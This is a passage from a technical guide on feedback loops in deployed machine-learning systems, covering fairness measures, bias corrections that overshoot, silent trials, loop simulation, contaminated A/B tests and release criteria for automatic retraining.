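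The log should include everything the system showed, not just what people clicked or rated. A recommender's log should record each item's position, the model version and the probability that the system would show the item in that position. A team can use these probabilities to weight clicks in the same way as police records. For a chatbot or coding assistant, the log should also include refusals, unanswered questions and failed tool calls, since a model can exploit any kind of failure that the training data leave out.

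Some of what users see should be random. Randomly swapping neighbouring results helps to separate the effect of an item's quality from the effect of its position, and reserved slots give new items a chance to be seen. The random choices should come only from items that have passed the platform's safety checks. A chatbot's developers can keep a small random group of users on an older version, which helps to show whether a change in ratings comes from the new model or from the users.

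Finally, the team should judge quality with a measure that isn't part of the reward. Experts could grade a random sample of replies without seeing the users' ratings, or a coding company could check whether accepted code still works a month later. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, so that charm can't make up for a bad answer. That would be sensible, but the helpfulness score would then be part of the reward, so the team would need a different measure to decide whether to release the model.

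## Correcting bias automatically inside the loop

Many correction loops also compare how a model treats different groups of people. A lender's system might calculate approval rates for men and women every week and start a repair when they differ by more than five percentage points. It can *reweight* the training data so that one group's records count for more, retrain the model under a constraint that limits the gap, or leave the model unchanged and adjust the score each group needs for approval.

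A gap between groups doesn't show why they differ. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, points out that correcting biased data generally requires knowing how the measurements are biased, or deciding what the data would look like without bias. Setting a limit on the gap does neither, so someone has to do one or the other when designing the repair.

### What to compare

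*Equal selection rates*, also called demographic parity, means that the model approves the same share of each group. *Equal error rates*, or equalized odds, means that it rejects the same share of good borrowers in each group and approves the same share of bad ones. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires only that it reject the same share of good borrowers in each group. *Equal predictive values* means that predictions of repayment are correct equally often in each group, and so are predictions of default.

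If groups differ in how often they repay, a model that meets one of these standards will usually fail the others. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group 1 would repay, compared with 50 of 100 in group 2. In both groups, the model correctly classifies 90% of the applicants who would repay and 90% of those who wouldn't.

| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers rejected | 10% | 10% |
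| Bad borrowers approved | 10% | 10% |
| Applicants approved | 74% | 50% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 97% | 90% |
| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | 69% | 90% |

Only the error rates are equal. If one automatic repair targets error rates and another targets approval rates, each will undo the other's corrections, so people need to choose the measure before they automate anything. A lender can calculate approval rates from a list of its decisions, but the other measures require outcomes, which it has only for the applicants it approved.

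### Accurate for both groups and still unequal

Even complete outcome data can hide a bias that the loop created. Suppose two groups of creators make equally good videos, each with a signal of 2 minutes. Feedback strength is 0.2 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2, perhaps because the page design gives a highly ranked video from group 2 a bigger boost. By the rule for repeated retraining, the predictions settle at s / (1 − b):

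- Group 1: 2 / (1 − 0.2) = 2.5 minutes
- Group 2: 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5 minutes

People then watch group 1's videos for 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.5 minutes and group 2's for 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 minutes. A monitor that compares predictions with recorded watch times detects no error in either group, and further retraining changes nothing. But the platform rates group 2's videos twice as highly as equally good ones from group 1. A better video from group 1, with a signal of 3 minutes, would have a predicted watch time of 3.75 minutes and still rank below group 2's.

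A monitor that compared average predictions would detect the gap but wouldn't show whether group 2's videos were better. The table shows what happens if the system responds to the gap anyway, assuming the groups have equal numbers of videos.

| Repair | Predictions (groups 1 and 2) | Recorded minutes | What a monitor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 and 5 | 2.5 and 5 | Accurate but unequal |
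| Force one shared prediction at every retraining | 3.33 and 3.33 | 2.67 and 4 | Equal, but too high for group 1 and too low for group 2 |
| Give each group a penalty equal to its feedback strength | 2 and 2 | 2.4 and 3.2 | Equal, but too low for both |

Only the last repair recovers the videos' real quality, but it scores lowest on accuracy, so a pipeline that releases whichever model best fits recent data would reject it. The repair also requires an estimate of b for each group, which the operator can get by randomly varying predictions within that group.

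A one-off correction wears off. If the system sets both predictions to 3.75 once and then goes back to ordinary retraining, the gap is 1.5 minutes after one round, 2 after two and 2.2 after three, and it continues to grow back towards 2.5. With a limit of 2 minutes, the alarm would keep going off every third round.

### How a fair model becomes unfair in use

A model can also pass a fairness test before release and fail it afterwards because people acted on its predictions. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, proved that this can happen even if the people are exactly the same before and after release. Predictive values and error rates depend on outcomes, which change when decisions change.

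In their loan example, a model predicts which applicants will become homeowners. High-income applicants make up 80% of one group and 60% of the other, poorer group. Before the model is introduced, lenders approve 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income ones. The same shares of high- and low-income applicants would buy a home without a loan, and getting a loan multiplies the odds of buying by ten. The model uses only income, and its predictions are equally reliable for both groups.

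Loan officers then use the predictions to help the poorer group, approving more of the applicants whom the model does not expect to buy a home. By the paper's figures, if approvals for these applicants rose from 30% to 90%, the share who became homeowners would rise from 45% to 76%. The policy's success would make the model fail the test of equal predictive values, because its negative predictions would be right for only 24% of these applicants, compared with 55% in the other group.

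An automatic repair could undo that success. If the system retrained the model with group membership as an input, the new model would predict that low-income applicants from the poorer group will become homeowners. Officers who reserve the extra approvals for people with negative predictions would stop giving them to these applicants, and homeownership would fall back to 45%. The next retraining would restart the cycle, as with the hospital that kept starting and stopping treatment.

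Mishler and Dalmasso's other example uses a predictor based on a random number unrelated to the applicants. Before release, its error rates are equal because it is equally useless for both groups. When officers approve more applicants with positive predictions in one group, the predictor becomes more accurate for that group, and the error rates are no longer equal. A fairness check on its own can therefore pass a useless model and fail it after it becomes more accurate.

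Under Mishler and Dalmasso's assumptions, selection rates that are equal before deployment stay equal afterward. A prediction depends only on a person's features, so if the same kinds of people keep applying, the share of each group that gets a positive prediction doesn't change, whatever happens to those people later. In a feedback loop, the mix of applicants may change, because some people stop applying after a refusal and others have new credit scores or have adjusted their records. The result also covers only the model's predictions, so officers who can override them can still approve the groups at different rates.

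### Comparing what would have happened

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging fairness by *counterfactual outcomes*, meaning what would happen to each person under one fixed decision. A hospital, for example, would measure how well its model predicts the complications patients would have if untreated. This accuracy stays the same even if doctors start treating more people in one group and the recorded outcomes change. A model with equal error rates across groups by this standard before release will therefore keep them afterwards, as long as the population stays the same.

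These outcomes are hard to estimate. Ordinary records may lack the information that guided the original decisions, as in the hospital where doctors could see at the bedside which cases were severe. And if doctors treat every high-risk patient in a group, the records contain no untreated ones to learn from.

Holdout sets and random approvals can supply the missing outcomes, but comparing groups takes more outcomes than estimating one overall rate. If a holdout of 100 patients includes ten from a minority group, an estimated risk of 40% for that group could be wrong by 30 percentage points in either direction. An automatic trigger that acted on such estimates would mostly respond to chance.

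### When badly served groups leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models sampling feedback as a series of rounds. In each round, users are more likely to leave if the model makes larger errors for them. New users arrive at a steady rate, and the next model trains on the users present at that point.

They proved that a loop can become unfair even if it starts with equal groups and equal errors. In one example, the right answer is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, but the model must give everyone the same answer. With equal numbers in each group, the best answer is 0, everyone has a squared error of 1, and about 37% of users stay each round. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the best answer moves towards that group's right answer, so its error falls and more of its members stay. With these numbers,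 a small imbalance grows by about 10% a round, and the model eventually serves only one group.

Ordinary training causes this because it minimises average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. Hashimoto and colleagues replaced it with *distributionally robust optimization*, a form of training for the worst case. It ignores errors below a cut-off and squares the amount by which larger errors exceed it. If the cut-off is 0.5, an error of 0.6 counts as 0.01 and an error of 1 counts as 0.25, so training concentrates on the people the model serves worst. The operator does not need to know who belongs to which group, and only has to decide how small a group to protect, as a share of all users.

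The method provably limits the average error of any group at least that large. It also keeps such a group from shrinking below that share if the worst-case error stays low enough, which Hashimoto and colleagues admit is hard to check in practice. In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training worked at first, but in most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. Worst-case training held accuracy at around 80%.

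They also tested the idea on people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained ten versions, using each of the two training methods on five mixtures of tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. A thousand online workers each copied ten tweets with one version and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard-American English tweets. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the loop from the workers' answers because running it live would have cost too much.

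They warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people for whom the model makes the largest errors may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. Corrupted records also produce large errors, so worst-case training can concentrate on bad data. An automatic loop therefore has to check for corrupted records before this training begins.

### Fairness rules that help or harm borrowers later

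Being selected can leave a person worse off. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) simulated one round of lending, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, to examine how fairness rules affect borrowers' later scores. Repaying raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150, so a loan raised scores on average only for people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

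A loan helps borrowers on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%, but a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns from a repaid loan needs that chance to be above 80%. If the bank maximises profit, it turns away people between 67% and 80%, and a fairness rule that gets them loans will help them on average. A rule that extends lending to people below 67% will hurt them on average. For example, if 100 extra loans go to people with a 60% chance of repaying, 60 of them gain 75 points and 40 lose 150, an average loss of 15 points.

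In this simulation, equal selection rates led the bank to approve too many Black borrowers, and the group's average score fell. Under equal opportunity, the average score did not fall, and it changed about as much as when the bank maximised profit. When Liu and colleagues made a default cost ten times the profit on a repaid loan, the bank lent more cautiously, and neither fairness rule lowered the group's average score. The effect of equal selection rates on borrowers therefore depended on the bank's profit margin, which a fairness monitor doesn't measure.

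Equal opportunity isn't always the safer rule. Liu and colleagues proved that either rule can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. They also found that fairness rules have more room to help when a bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because the bank would otherwise lend that group too little.

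Their alternative is to choose the lending policy that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most, within a limit on lost profit. This targets the desired result directly, but the bank has to predict how a loan will change someone's score. Any policy with different thresholds for different groups may also face legal challenges.

The simulation covers a single round, but an automatic loop could make the harm worse. Defaults would lower the group's scores, so fewer members would reach the threshold in the next round. The approval gap would reopen, and the system would lower the threshold again.

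### Checking a model against its predecessor

A fairness monitor can fail completely if its labels come from inside the loop. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of image classifiers, each on labels produced by the one before. On two digit datasets where colour marked artificial majority and minority groups, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations and the gaps between groups widened. But each model appeared nearly 100% accurate when compared with its predecessor's labels, with almost no difference in error rates between the groups.

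They then tried to correct the bias by *resampling*. For each training batch, they drew extra examples and used them to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label, as far as the supply allowed. This narrowed the gaps in selection rates and error rates on the digits and on a collection of celebrity photos. It did not help on FairFace, a collection of faces from seven racial groups, because the image generator that supplied the training pictures produced too few adequate faces from six of the groups.

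The fairness measures also diverged during the repair. On one digit dataset, the gap in selection rates kept shrinking after generation 15, but the gap in error rates began to grow. Wyllie and colleagues had built the original labels to favour the majority, so when resampling spread the favourable label more evenly, the changes counted as errors. An operator who believes the old labels are unfair should expect a successful correction to look worse on any measure that uses them as ground truth.

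The classifiers also did much better when real images with their original labels made up half the training data than when they were trained only on generated images without resampling. Adding resampling to this mixture made the classifiers fairer still, but it helped far less than it had with generated images alone.

Ordinary quality measures can also miss the problem in language models. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes repeatedly training language models on generated text, using a dataset of biographies. Gaps between demographic groups widened well before the usual signs of model collapse appeared, even while *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was improving. A loop that starts a repair only when quality drops would respond too late.

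### Corrections that overshoot

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) describes a correction that succeeds and then goes wrong. A college retrains its admissions model every year on a few human judgements and many of the model's own decisions. Applicants improve their applications to suit the previous year's model, and the model labels the improved applicants as qualified more often than they really are. Xie and Zhang proved that the model accepts a larger share of applicants each year, and eventually everyone if human judgements are scarce enough. In their experiments, one human label for every 20 model labels was usually too few.

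The share of applicants who are really qualified can fall at the same time. As admission gets easier, fewer people may need to improve.

Xie and Zhang slowed this down by having the model draw each applicant's label at random from its estimated probabilities. If it estimates that an applicant has a 70% chance of being qualified, it records "qualified" with a probability of 70% instead of always. They took the idea from Taori and Hashimoto, whose photo-tagging example shows why random labeling limits bias.

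They then compared two groups with identical abilities, one of which the human judges underrated. The table shows what they proved about the gap in acceptance rates.

| Retraining method | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary labels for both groups | Lasts until the college accepts everyone |
| Random labels for both groups | Stays the same in the long run |
| Random labels for the favoured group, ordinary labels for the other | Shrinks, then reverses and grows |

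With the mixed method, the underrated group overtakes the other and continues to pull ahead. In one simulation, the gap was smallest in the fifth round, and Xie and Zhang suggest stopping there. A monitor has to record which group is ahead as well as the size of the gap. If it records only the size, an automatic system may respond to the reversed gap by applying more of the treatment that caused it.

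Enforcing equal selection rates at every round may not help either. Xie and Zhang proved that if applicants know the admission threshold accurately enough, this constraint can keep a disadvantaged group behind when it might otherwise have overtaken the other. They count this as a loss for the group. But the groups would still be unequal if they swapped places, so the result is a weaker argument against constraints than it seems.

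Late data can cause overshooting even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose one group's approval rate is 10 percentage points below another's. Each month, the system adjusts the first group's threshold by enough to close the gap in its newest complete figures, which are two months old. The table shows the real gap, with negative numbers when the first group is ahead.

| Share of the gap corrected each month | Gap in months 0 to 7 |
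|---|---|
| All of it | 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0 |
| Half | 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.3, 0, 0.6 |
| A quarter | 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9, 1.1, 0.6, 0.4 |

A full correction closes the gap in the first month, but the system's figures don't show this yet, so it corrects the gap again. The advantage then passes back and forth between the groups forever. Correcting a quarter of the gap each month avoids this, and so does waiting for the figures to reflect each correction before making the next. The delay matters most for measures that use outcomes, because a lender may wait a year or more to find out who repays.

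A correction can also trigger the loop's other alarms. *Fairness Without Harm* (2024) notes that reweighting data, collecting new data and adding fairness penalties all create a further mismatch between the training data and the data the model is later used on, which tends to reduce its performance. This drop may trigger an accuracy monitor to restore the old model, and the fairness monitor will then start the correction again. To prevent this, both monitors should use the same release log, and someone should decide in advance how much accuracy loss to accept from a correction.

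### Measuring fairness over time

In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) survey research on this problem and conclude that rules designed for a single moment often fail to secure fairness over time and may amplify discrimination. They describe several long-term measures. One adds up the benefits each group receives over many rounds and compares the totals. Another, *equal improvability*, is met when rejected people in each group have the same chance of qualifying after a limited amount of effort.

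A total over several months can hide unfairness in individual months. In the table above, the gap under full correction adds up to zero over any six consecutive months, so a six-month total would show the two groups as equal. But a person who applied in a month when the gap went against their group had a lower chance of approval than someone in the other group, and an advantage for someone else in their group three months later does not help them. An operator should check both the total and the worst single period.

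### How well corrections have been tested

For *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a correction under realistic conditions, meaning a simulation with several rounds of retraining or a live trial. All but two were about recommenders. Seventeen of the 24 changed how the model learned, for example by weighting its training errors differently, and most of the others changed the data or the model's outputs.

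Thirteen studies reported only performance, such as clicks, and four reported only fairness. Six recommender studies and one study of loans, healthcare and policing reported both. Without both kinds of measure, readers can't tell how much performance a fairer system loses or whether a more accurate one is less fair. The studies also measured fairness differently. Several measured how evenly a system spread attention across items, which may reveal little about how it treats groups of people.

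Stoecker and colleagues searched only a few databases, so they may have missed relevant work, especially outside recommendation. They also required repeated or live testing, which excluded most of the field. They cite an earlier survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used fixed datasets and never updated the model. They also cite simulations in which corrections that worked at first failed after more rounds.

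Evidence on fairness from live trials is especially scarce. Ten of the 24 studies included a live trial, and only three of those reported any measure of fairness.

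## Testing the whole loop before release

Engineers usually test a new model on past records before releasing it. The result doesn't depend on how strong the feedback will be, because the new model's decisions can't change those records. Suppose two video platforms rank videos without any predictions, and people on both watch for 2 minutes on average. Once a model is in use, feedback strength will be 0.5 on the first platform and 1.2 on the second. A model that predicts 2 minutes matches the average in both sets of records. After release, retraining makes the first platform's predictions settle at 4 minutes, while the second's keep rising.

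A *silent trial* runs the model on live cases but hides its output from everyone who makes decisions, so it can't reveal feedback either. On both platforms, the silent model would predict 2 minutes and people would watch for 2 minutes.

### What a silent trial does find

Silent trials are still worth running because they expose faults that don't show up in past data. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe a system for running models inside the electronic records of Stanford Health Care. From January 11 to February 15, 2023, they used it to test 12 models that predict whether a laboratory result, such as a patient's sodium level, will be abnormal. Each model made a prediction when a clinician signed the order for the test, but no clinician saw the prediction.

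All 12 models ranked patients less accurately in the live trial than on records from 2015 to 2021. AUROC fell by about 0.05 on average. The smallest drop was 0.01, for calcium (0.80 to 0.79), and the largest was 0.08, for sodium (0.79 to 0.71). The potassium model fell from 0.67 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Corbin and colleagues suggest that the data may have drifted, that some inputs in the research database weren't yet available when a doctor placed an order, and that the research and live databases didn't match perfectly. Retraining on newer records from the same research database might help with the drift but wouldn't fix the other two problems. A silent trial can therefore stop a team from building an automatic repair for a problem caused by faulty data.

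The models' purpose was to discourage tests with predictable results. Corbin and colleagues warn that doctors who followed the models would skip the most predictable tests, leaving only the harder cases in the records. The models would then look worse, and the next versions would learn from an unrepresentative set of patients. The silent trial couldn't show this because doctors never saw the predictions.

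Other silent trials have also found lower performance than on past data. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports one that ran for three months in 2025 and covered 884 clinical notes. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a recent review found no formal guidance for designing silent trials and wide variation in how researchers run and report them.

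A team should keep the records from a silent trial, because they are the last complete set that the new model has not influenced. An older model may still have influenced them, as happened with the data for SPARRA version 4.

### Simulating the full cycle

A team can look for feedback before release by simulating the people as well as the model. The team has to specify how predictions become decisions, how each decision changes people, and which of those changes reach the records. The simulation then repeats the cycle for many rounds, retraining the model whenever the real system would.

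*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for many combinations of settings. Some settings are design choices, such as a bank's lending rule. Others are uncertain assumptions about the world, such as how many points a borrower's credit score loses after a default, which the paper varies between 16 and 40. Because chance affects each run, the tool repeats every combination until the average result is stable. A regression then estimates how much of the variation in unfairness each setting explains.

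They tried the tool on three systems, with environments based on earlier research.

| System | Combinations | Unfairness measured | Average change during the run | Most important setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 768 | Gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants | Rose by 3.2% | Lending rule (77% of variation) |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Gap in average score between men and women | Rose from 0.3% to 2.9% | Type of model (97%) |
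| Police patrols | 105 | Differences between districts in predicted hotspots | Rose from 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crime discovered outside hotspots (69%) |

In the opioid simulation, patients with high risk scores could be denied adequate medication and go to hospital more often, which could raise their scores again. The risk score at which doctors cut a prescription explained less than 1% of the variation, so comparing types of model would help a team concerned about this gap more than debating the threshold. In the policing simulation, unfairness grew less when police discovered more crime outside the predicted hotspots.

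Running every combination can be slow. The 105 policing combinations took about 119 hours. The tool can instead run a small selection in which every pair of values appears together at least once. For loans, this cut the number of combinations from 768 to 33 and the running time from 2.3 hours to six minutes, and the ranking of the settings stayed similar.

The percentages depend on the range of values tried. If the researchers had considered a wider range of patient behaviour, the type of model would probably have explained less. FairSense checks only for growing unfairness, so a team testing a correction loop should also record the predictions in every round. The test should include the loop's real triggers, delays and bias corrections, since a correction based on old figures can overshoot.

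### How a simulator can be wrong

She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against real systems. A full check would require deploying every combination on real people, which they call ethically questionable. They note that their results agree with those of Liu and colleagues on lending and Ensign and colleagues on policing, but this is weak support because they based their simulated environments partly on those studies.

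A modest error in an assumption can change the outcome a lot. With a signal of 2 minutes, predictions settle at 4 minutes if feedback strength is 0.5 and at 10 minutes if it is 0.8. If a simulator leaves out one of the ways the model's decisions affect later data, such as rejected applicants who stop applying, it will show no harm from that effect, however many times it is run.

The simulator can be tested by starting it from two-year-old records and comparing its output with what happened next. A poor match shows something is wrong, but a good match doesn't prove that the simulator models the feedback correctly, because outside drift can produce the same predictions.

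A better check is to measure feedback strength by randomly varying the predictions. If the simulator assumes a strength of 0.5 and the experiment gives 0.8, the team should correct the simulator and run it again. After release, the team can keep comparing new records with the simulator's forecasts, as She and colleagues recommend.

### A/B tests that contaminate themselves

A live A/B test can reveal feedback because people act on the predictions. But companies often train both versions on the same pool of data, so each version learns from the other's decisions. Jeunen (2023) points out in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* that this undermines the usual conclusions from such tests, which assume that the two versions don't affect each other.

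Suppose a company tests two versions of a video recommender. The exploring version gives 10% of its slots to untested videos, which people watch for 2 minutes on average, and the rest to the best video found so far. The cautious version shows only the best video found so far, which at first is one that people watch for 4 minutes. During the test, the exploring version discovers a video that people watch for 5 minutes, and both versions start using it. The cautious version now averages 5 minutes and the exploring version 4.7, so the company releases the cautious one. But the cautious version would have stayed at 4 minutes without the exploring version's discovery, and after release it will find nothing better than the 5-minute video.

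Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved that sharing data between the two algorithms in a test can reverse its result. They measured each algorithm's total shortfall compared with always showing the best item. When an algorithm that never explores runs alone, its expected shortfall grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with one that explores enough, its expected shortfall never exceeds a fixed amount, while the exploring algorithm's keeps growing, so the worse algorithm wins the test. In the cases they analysed where the worse algorithm explores too much, the better one still wins when data is shared.

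One suggested way to check for a false winner is to raise its share of traffic in steps. If average performance across all users falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the test has probably picked the wrong version.

Shared data can also hide runaway feedback. Suppose a new model with a feedback strength of 1.2 serves 10% of viewers, and the other 90% watch for 2 minutes whatever it predicts. If the model trains on everyone's data, the average it learns from is 2 + 0.12 × prediction, and its predictions settle at 2.27 minutes. After full release, retraining raises them to 4.73 minutes, then 7.67, and they keep rising. The team can detect the problem during the trial only if it checks the 10% separately, because those viewers watch for 4.73 minutes while the model predicts 2.27.

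Evidence from live systems suggests that contamination is a practical problem. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines a test in which a large recommender showed more recent content to users in randomly chosen countries. The other countries kept the old version, but those whose viewing overlapped most with the treated countries also began watching more recent content. The old version had probably learned from the shared data which new items people liked. This is a correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues don't regard it as rigorous causal evidence.

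A test can also understate a good change. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that a redesign of thumbnail images at Roblox, a gaming platform, had no significant effect in two A/B tests but had a positive effect after each launch. Creators may have improved their images only once many people could see the new format. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other changes after launch could have contributed.

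### Keeping the two versions apart

The simplest remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users. *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a team that did this by tagging every decision and outcome with the test and version it came from. This suits a correction loop because each arm then contains a complete loop. However, each model has less data, and if the arms are unequal, the model in the smaller arm is affected more. A company can avoid that imbalance by comparing two arms of equal size and leaving all other users out of the analysis.

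Another remedy is to train both versions on the pooled data but weight each record. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) trains an extra model to estimate how likely each record was to come from each version. Suppose half of all users get the new version, but 30% of records about short videos come from them. Those records get a weight of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 when training the new version and 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 when training the old one. Records that are equally likely under both versions get a weight of 1, so both models can use them fully.

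Si compared four methods in a simulation with 1.28 million users per test, repeated 100 times. The last column comes from tests in which the two versions were identical, so a standard statistical test should have given a false positive only 5% of the time.

| Training method | Average error in the estimated effect on watch time | Spread between repeated tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
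| No retraining during the test | 0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Separate data | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Weighted data | 0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

Training each arm's model only on data from that arm removed most of the error but produced a false alarm in two out of three tests. The standard test treats users as independent, but everyone in an arm gets recommendations from the same model, so a chance difference between the two models affects all of them. Weighting did better on watch time but had a 45% false-alarm rate for the share of short videos. A team should therefore test two identical versions first, to see how far they drift apart by chance. Freezing both models gives few false alarms but removes the retraining that the team needs to test.

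A third option is to assign whole sites or clusters of similar users to different model versions. Each hospital, for example, could use one version and retrain it on its own records. This makes the result less precise. With five hospitals in each arm, one unusual hospital can distort the result however many patients it treats. Clusters also help only to the extent that they are separate, so assigning by country works less well when people in different countries watch the same videos.

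A platform company can split its items as well as its users, as Su and colleagues did with videos. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations of three designs, splitting both was generally the most effective and clustering was the least effective. But splitting leaves each version with fewer items to recommend and less data to learn from, which can create an error in the opposite direction.

A live test by Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, suggests that separate data may not be enough. Their company's models bid for advertising space, and a record exists only when a bid wins. They first gave a new model all the traffic for two days to create a reference trained without contamination. The new and old models then shared traffic for two days. Finally, they trained further copies on different selections of the data and ran them alongside the reference for three days.

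The reference's cost per click was 19.6 in local currency. The copy trained on shared data and the copy trained only on the new model's records should have matched it, but their costs were 9.7 and 10.7. The cost was 20.0 for a copy trained without the old model's records wherever the new model would have bid less. The test covered one advertiser and the confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. In the same study's simulation, separate data came much closer to the reference than shared data did. The method also requires giving an untested model all the traffic for a while, which would be hard to justify in a hospital.

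### How long a trial has to run

A trial has to last long enough for the loop to approach its end state. If each round leaves a share r of the gap to the stable point, the number of rounds needed to close 90% of the gap is:

rounds = log(0.1) / log(r)

| Share of the gap left each round (r) | Rounds to close 90% | Gap closed after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 10.3 | 49% |
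| 0.9 | 21.9 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 44.9 | 14% |

If each retraining leaves 80% of the remaining distance to a loop's settling point, a loop that retrains monthly takes 11 months to cover 90% of the distance. A three-month pilot covers less than half. Suppose the gap between two groups' approval rates starts at zero and will settle at 10 percentage points. It will be 2 points after the first round, 3.6 after the second and 4.9 after the third. If the limit is 5 points, the loop will pass the pilot even though the gap will eventually reach twice the limit.

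The team can estimate the end state from the changes between rounds. Here the last two changes are 1.6 and 1.28 points, so r is 1.28 / 1.6 = 0.8. The remaining change is the last change multiplied by r / (1 − r), which is 1.28 × 4 = 5.1 points, giving a final gap of 10 points. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in r. If noise made r look like 0.9, the same last change would imply a final gap of about 16 points. The estimate can show that the pilot is too short, but it isn't reliable enough to justify approving a release.

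More frequent retraining can shorten a trial. Cursor, which can release a new coding model every five hours, could complete 11 rounds in just over two days. A lender can't do the same, because retraining every week wouldn't make borrowers repay or default any sooner. Slow effects, such as creators changing what they make, also take time to appear, however many rounds are run. For this reason, Su and colleagues measured the growth in successful videos over both seven days and three months.

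Running two copies of the loop from different starting points gives more information in the same time, if each copy trains on its own data. With a signal of 2 and a feedback strength of 0.5, a copy that starts at 0 goes to 2, 3 and 3.5, while one that starts at 8 goes to 6, 5 and 4.5. After three rounds, the stable point probably lies between 3.5 and 4.5. If the copies stay apart, the result may depend on where the loop started, as it did for the police patrols in the urn model.

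### A test plan

1. **Test on past data, then run a silent trial.** Fix missing inputs and mismatched databases, and keep the silent trial's records.
2. **Simulate the whole loop.** Vary every uncertain assumption across its plausible range, and redesign the loop if it fails anywhere in that range.
3. **Run a small live trial.** Let each arm retrain on its own data, include a pair of identical arms to measure chance differences, and keep a holdout set.
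4. **Continue for enough rounds.** Use the highest plausible value of r to calculate how many, and update the figure as results arrive.
5. **Apply the release criteria.** Set the limits before the trial begins, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

The numbers in the table are examples, and a system that could seriously harm people needs stricter ones.

| What to check | Pass | Fail |
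|---|---|---|
| Settling: how much predictions for a fixed set of cases change between versions | Changes shrink over at least five rounds to the level seen between identical arms | Changes grow, or stay above that level without shrinking |
| Oscillation: the direction of changes in predictions and decisions, for each group | Any swings get smaller, and no group's usual decision switches more than once | Two swings in a row are at least as large as the one before, or a group's usual decision keeps switching |
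| Group gaps: the chosen fairness measure, including which group is ahead | The worst round and the estimated final gap are both within 5 points, allowing for uncertainty | Either is clearly above 5 points, or the lead changes hands and the new gap keeps growing |
| Data the model did not influence: error on the holdout set, overall and for each group | The latest version's error is at most 2% higher than the first version's | Its error is more than 2% higher, even if its error on ordinary records has fallen |

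The oscillation check covers decisions because predictions can appear to settle while decisions keep switching, as in the hospital that trained on all its past records.

If the world is changing, successive model versions will keep differing even in a healthy loop. The team can compare them with a series of models trained only on holdout data. If the holdout-trained models change by the same amount, outside drift is the likely cause.

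A result that meets neither the pass nor the fail condition is inconclusive, and the team should extend the trial. In a small group, for instance, the gap might be anywhere between 1 and 9 points.

The team should also test the criteria on simulated loops with known faults, such as a feedback strength of 1.2 or a bias correction that relies on two-month-old figures. If a faulty loop passes, the team should tighten the criteria before the live trial.

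## Deciding what may run without a person and when it must stop

After a loop has met its release criteria in a trial, its operator still has to decide which parts may run unattended. "Automatic retraining" usually covers five separate actions, and the case for automating each is different.

| Action | Why automate it | Why involve a person |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | Software checks every group, every day, in the same way | Someone has to find the cause |
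| Recalibrating | It is quick and needs little data | It can change decisions without changing the ranking |
| Retraining a candidate model | It is repeatable and affects nobody until release | A poor choice of data or penalty can destabilise the loop |
| Changing a fairness threshold | Software can apply one rule consistently across many groups | The right size of the gap is a value judgement, and corrections can overshoot |
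| Releasing | The model can keep up with a changing world | The new model starts to affect people and later data |

Alarms are the easiest to automate, but their number has to be limited. With 200 daily checks that each have a 1% false-alarm rate, staff would get about two false alarms a day and might start to ignore alarms altogether.

*Recalibration* rescales predicted probabilities to match recorded rates and usually keeps the ranking of cases the same. It can still do as much damage as retraining. In the hospital where doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, rescaling a prediction of 40% to the recorded 20% would end treatment for those patients. Rescaling to match holdout cases avoids most of this problem.

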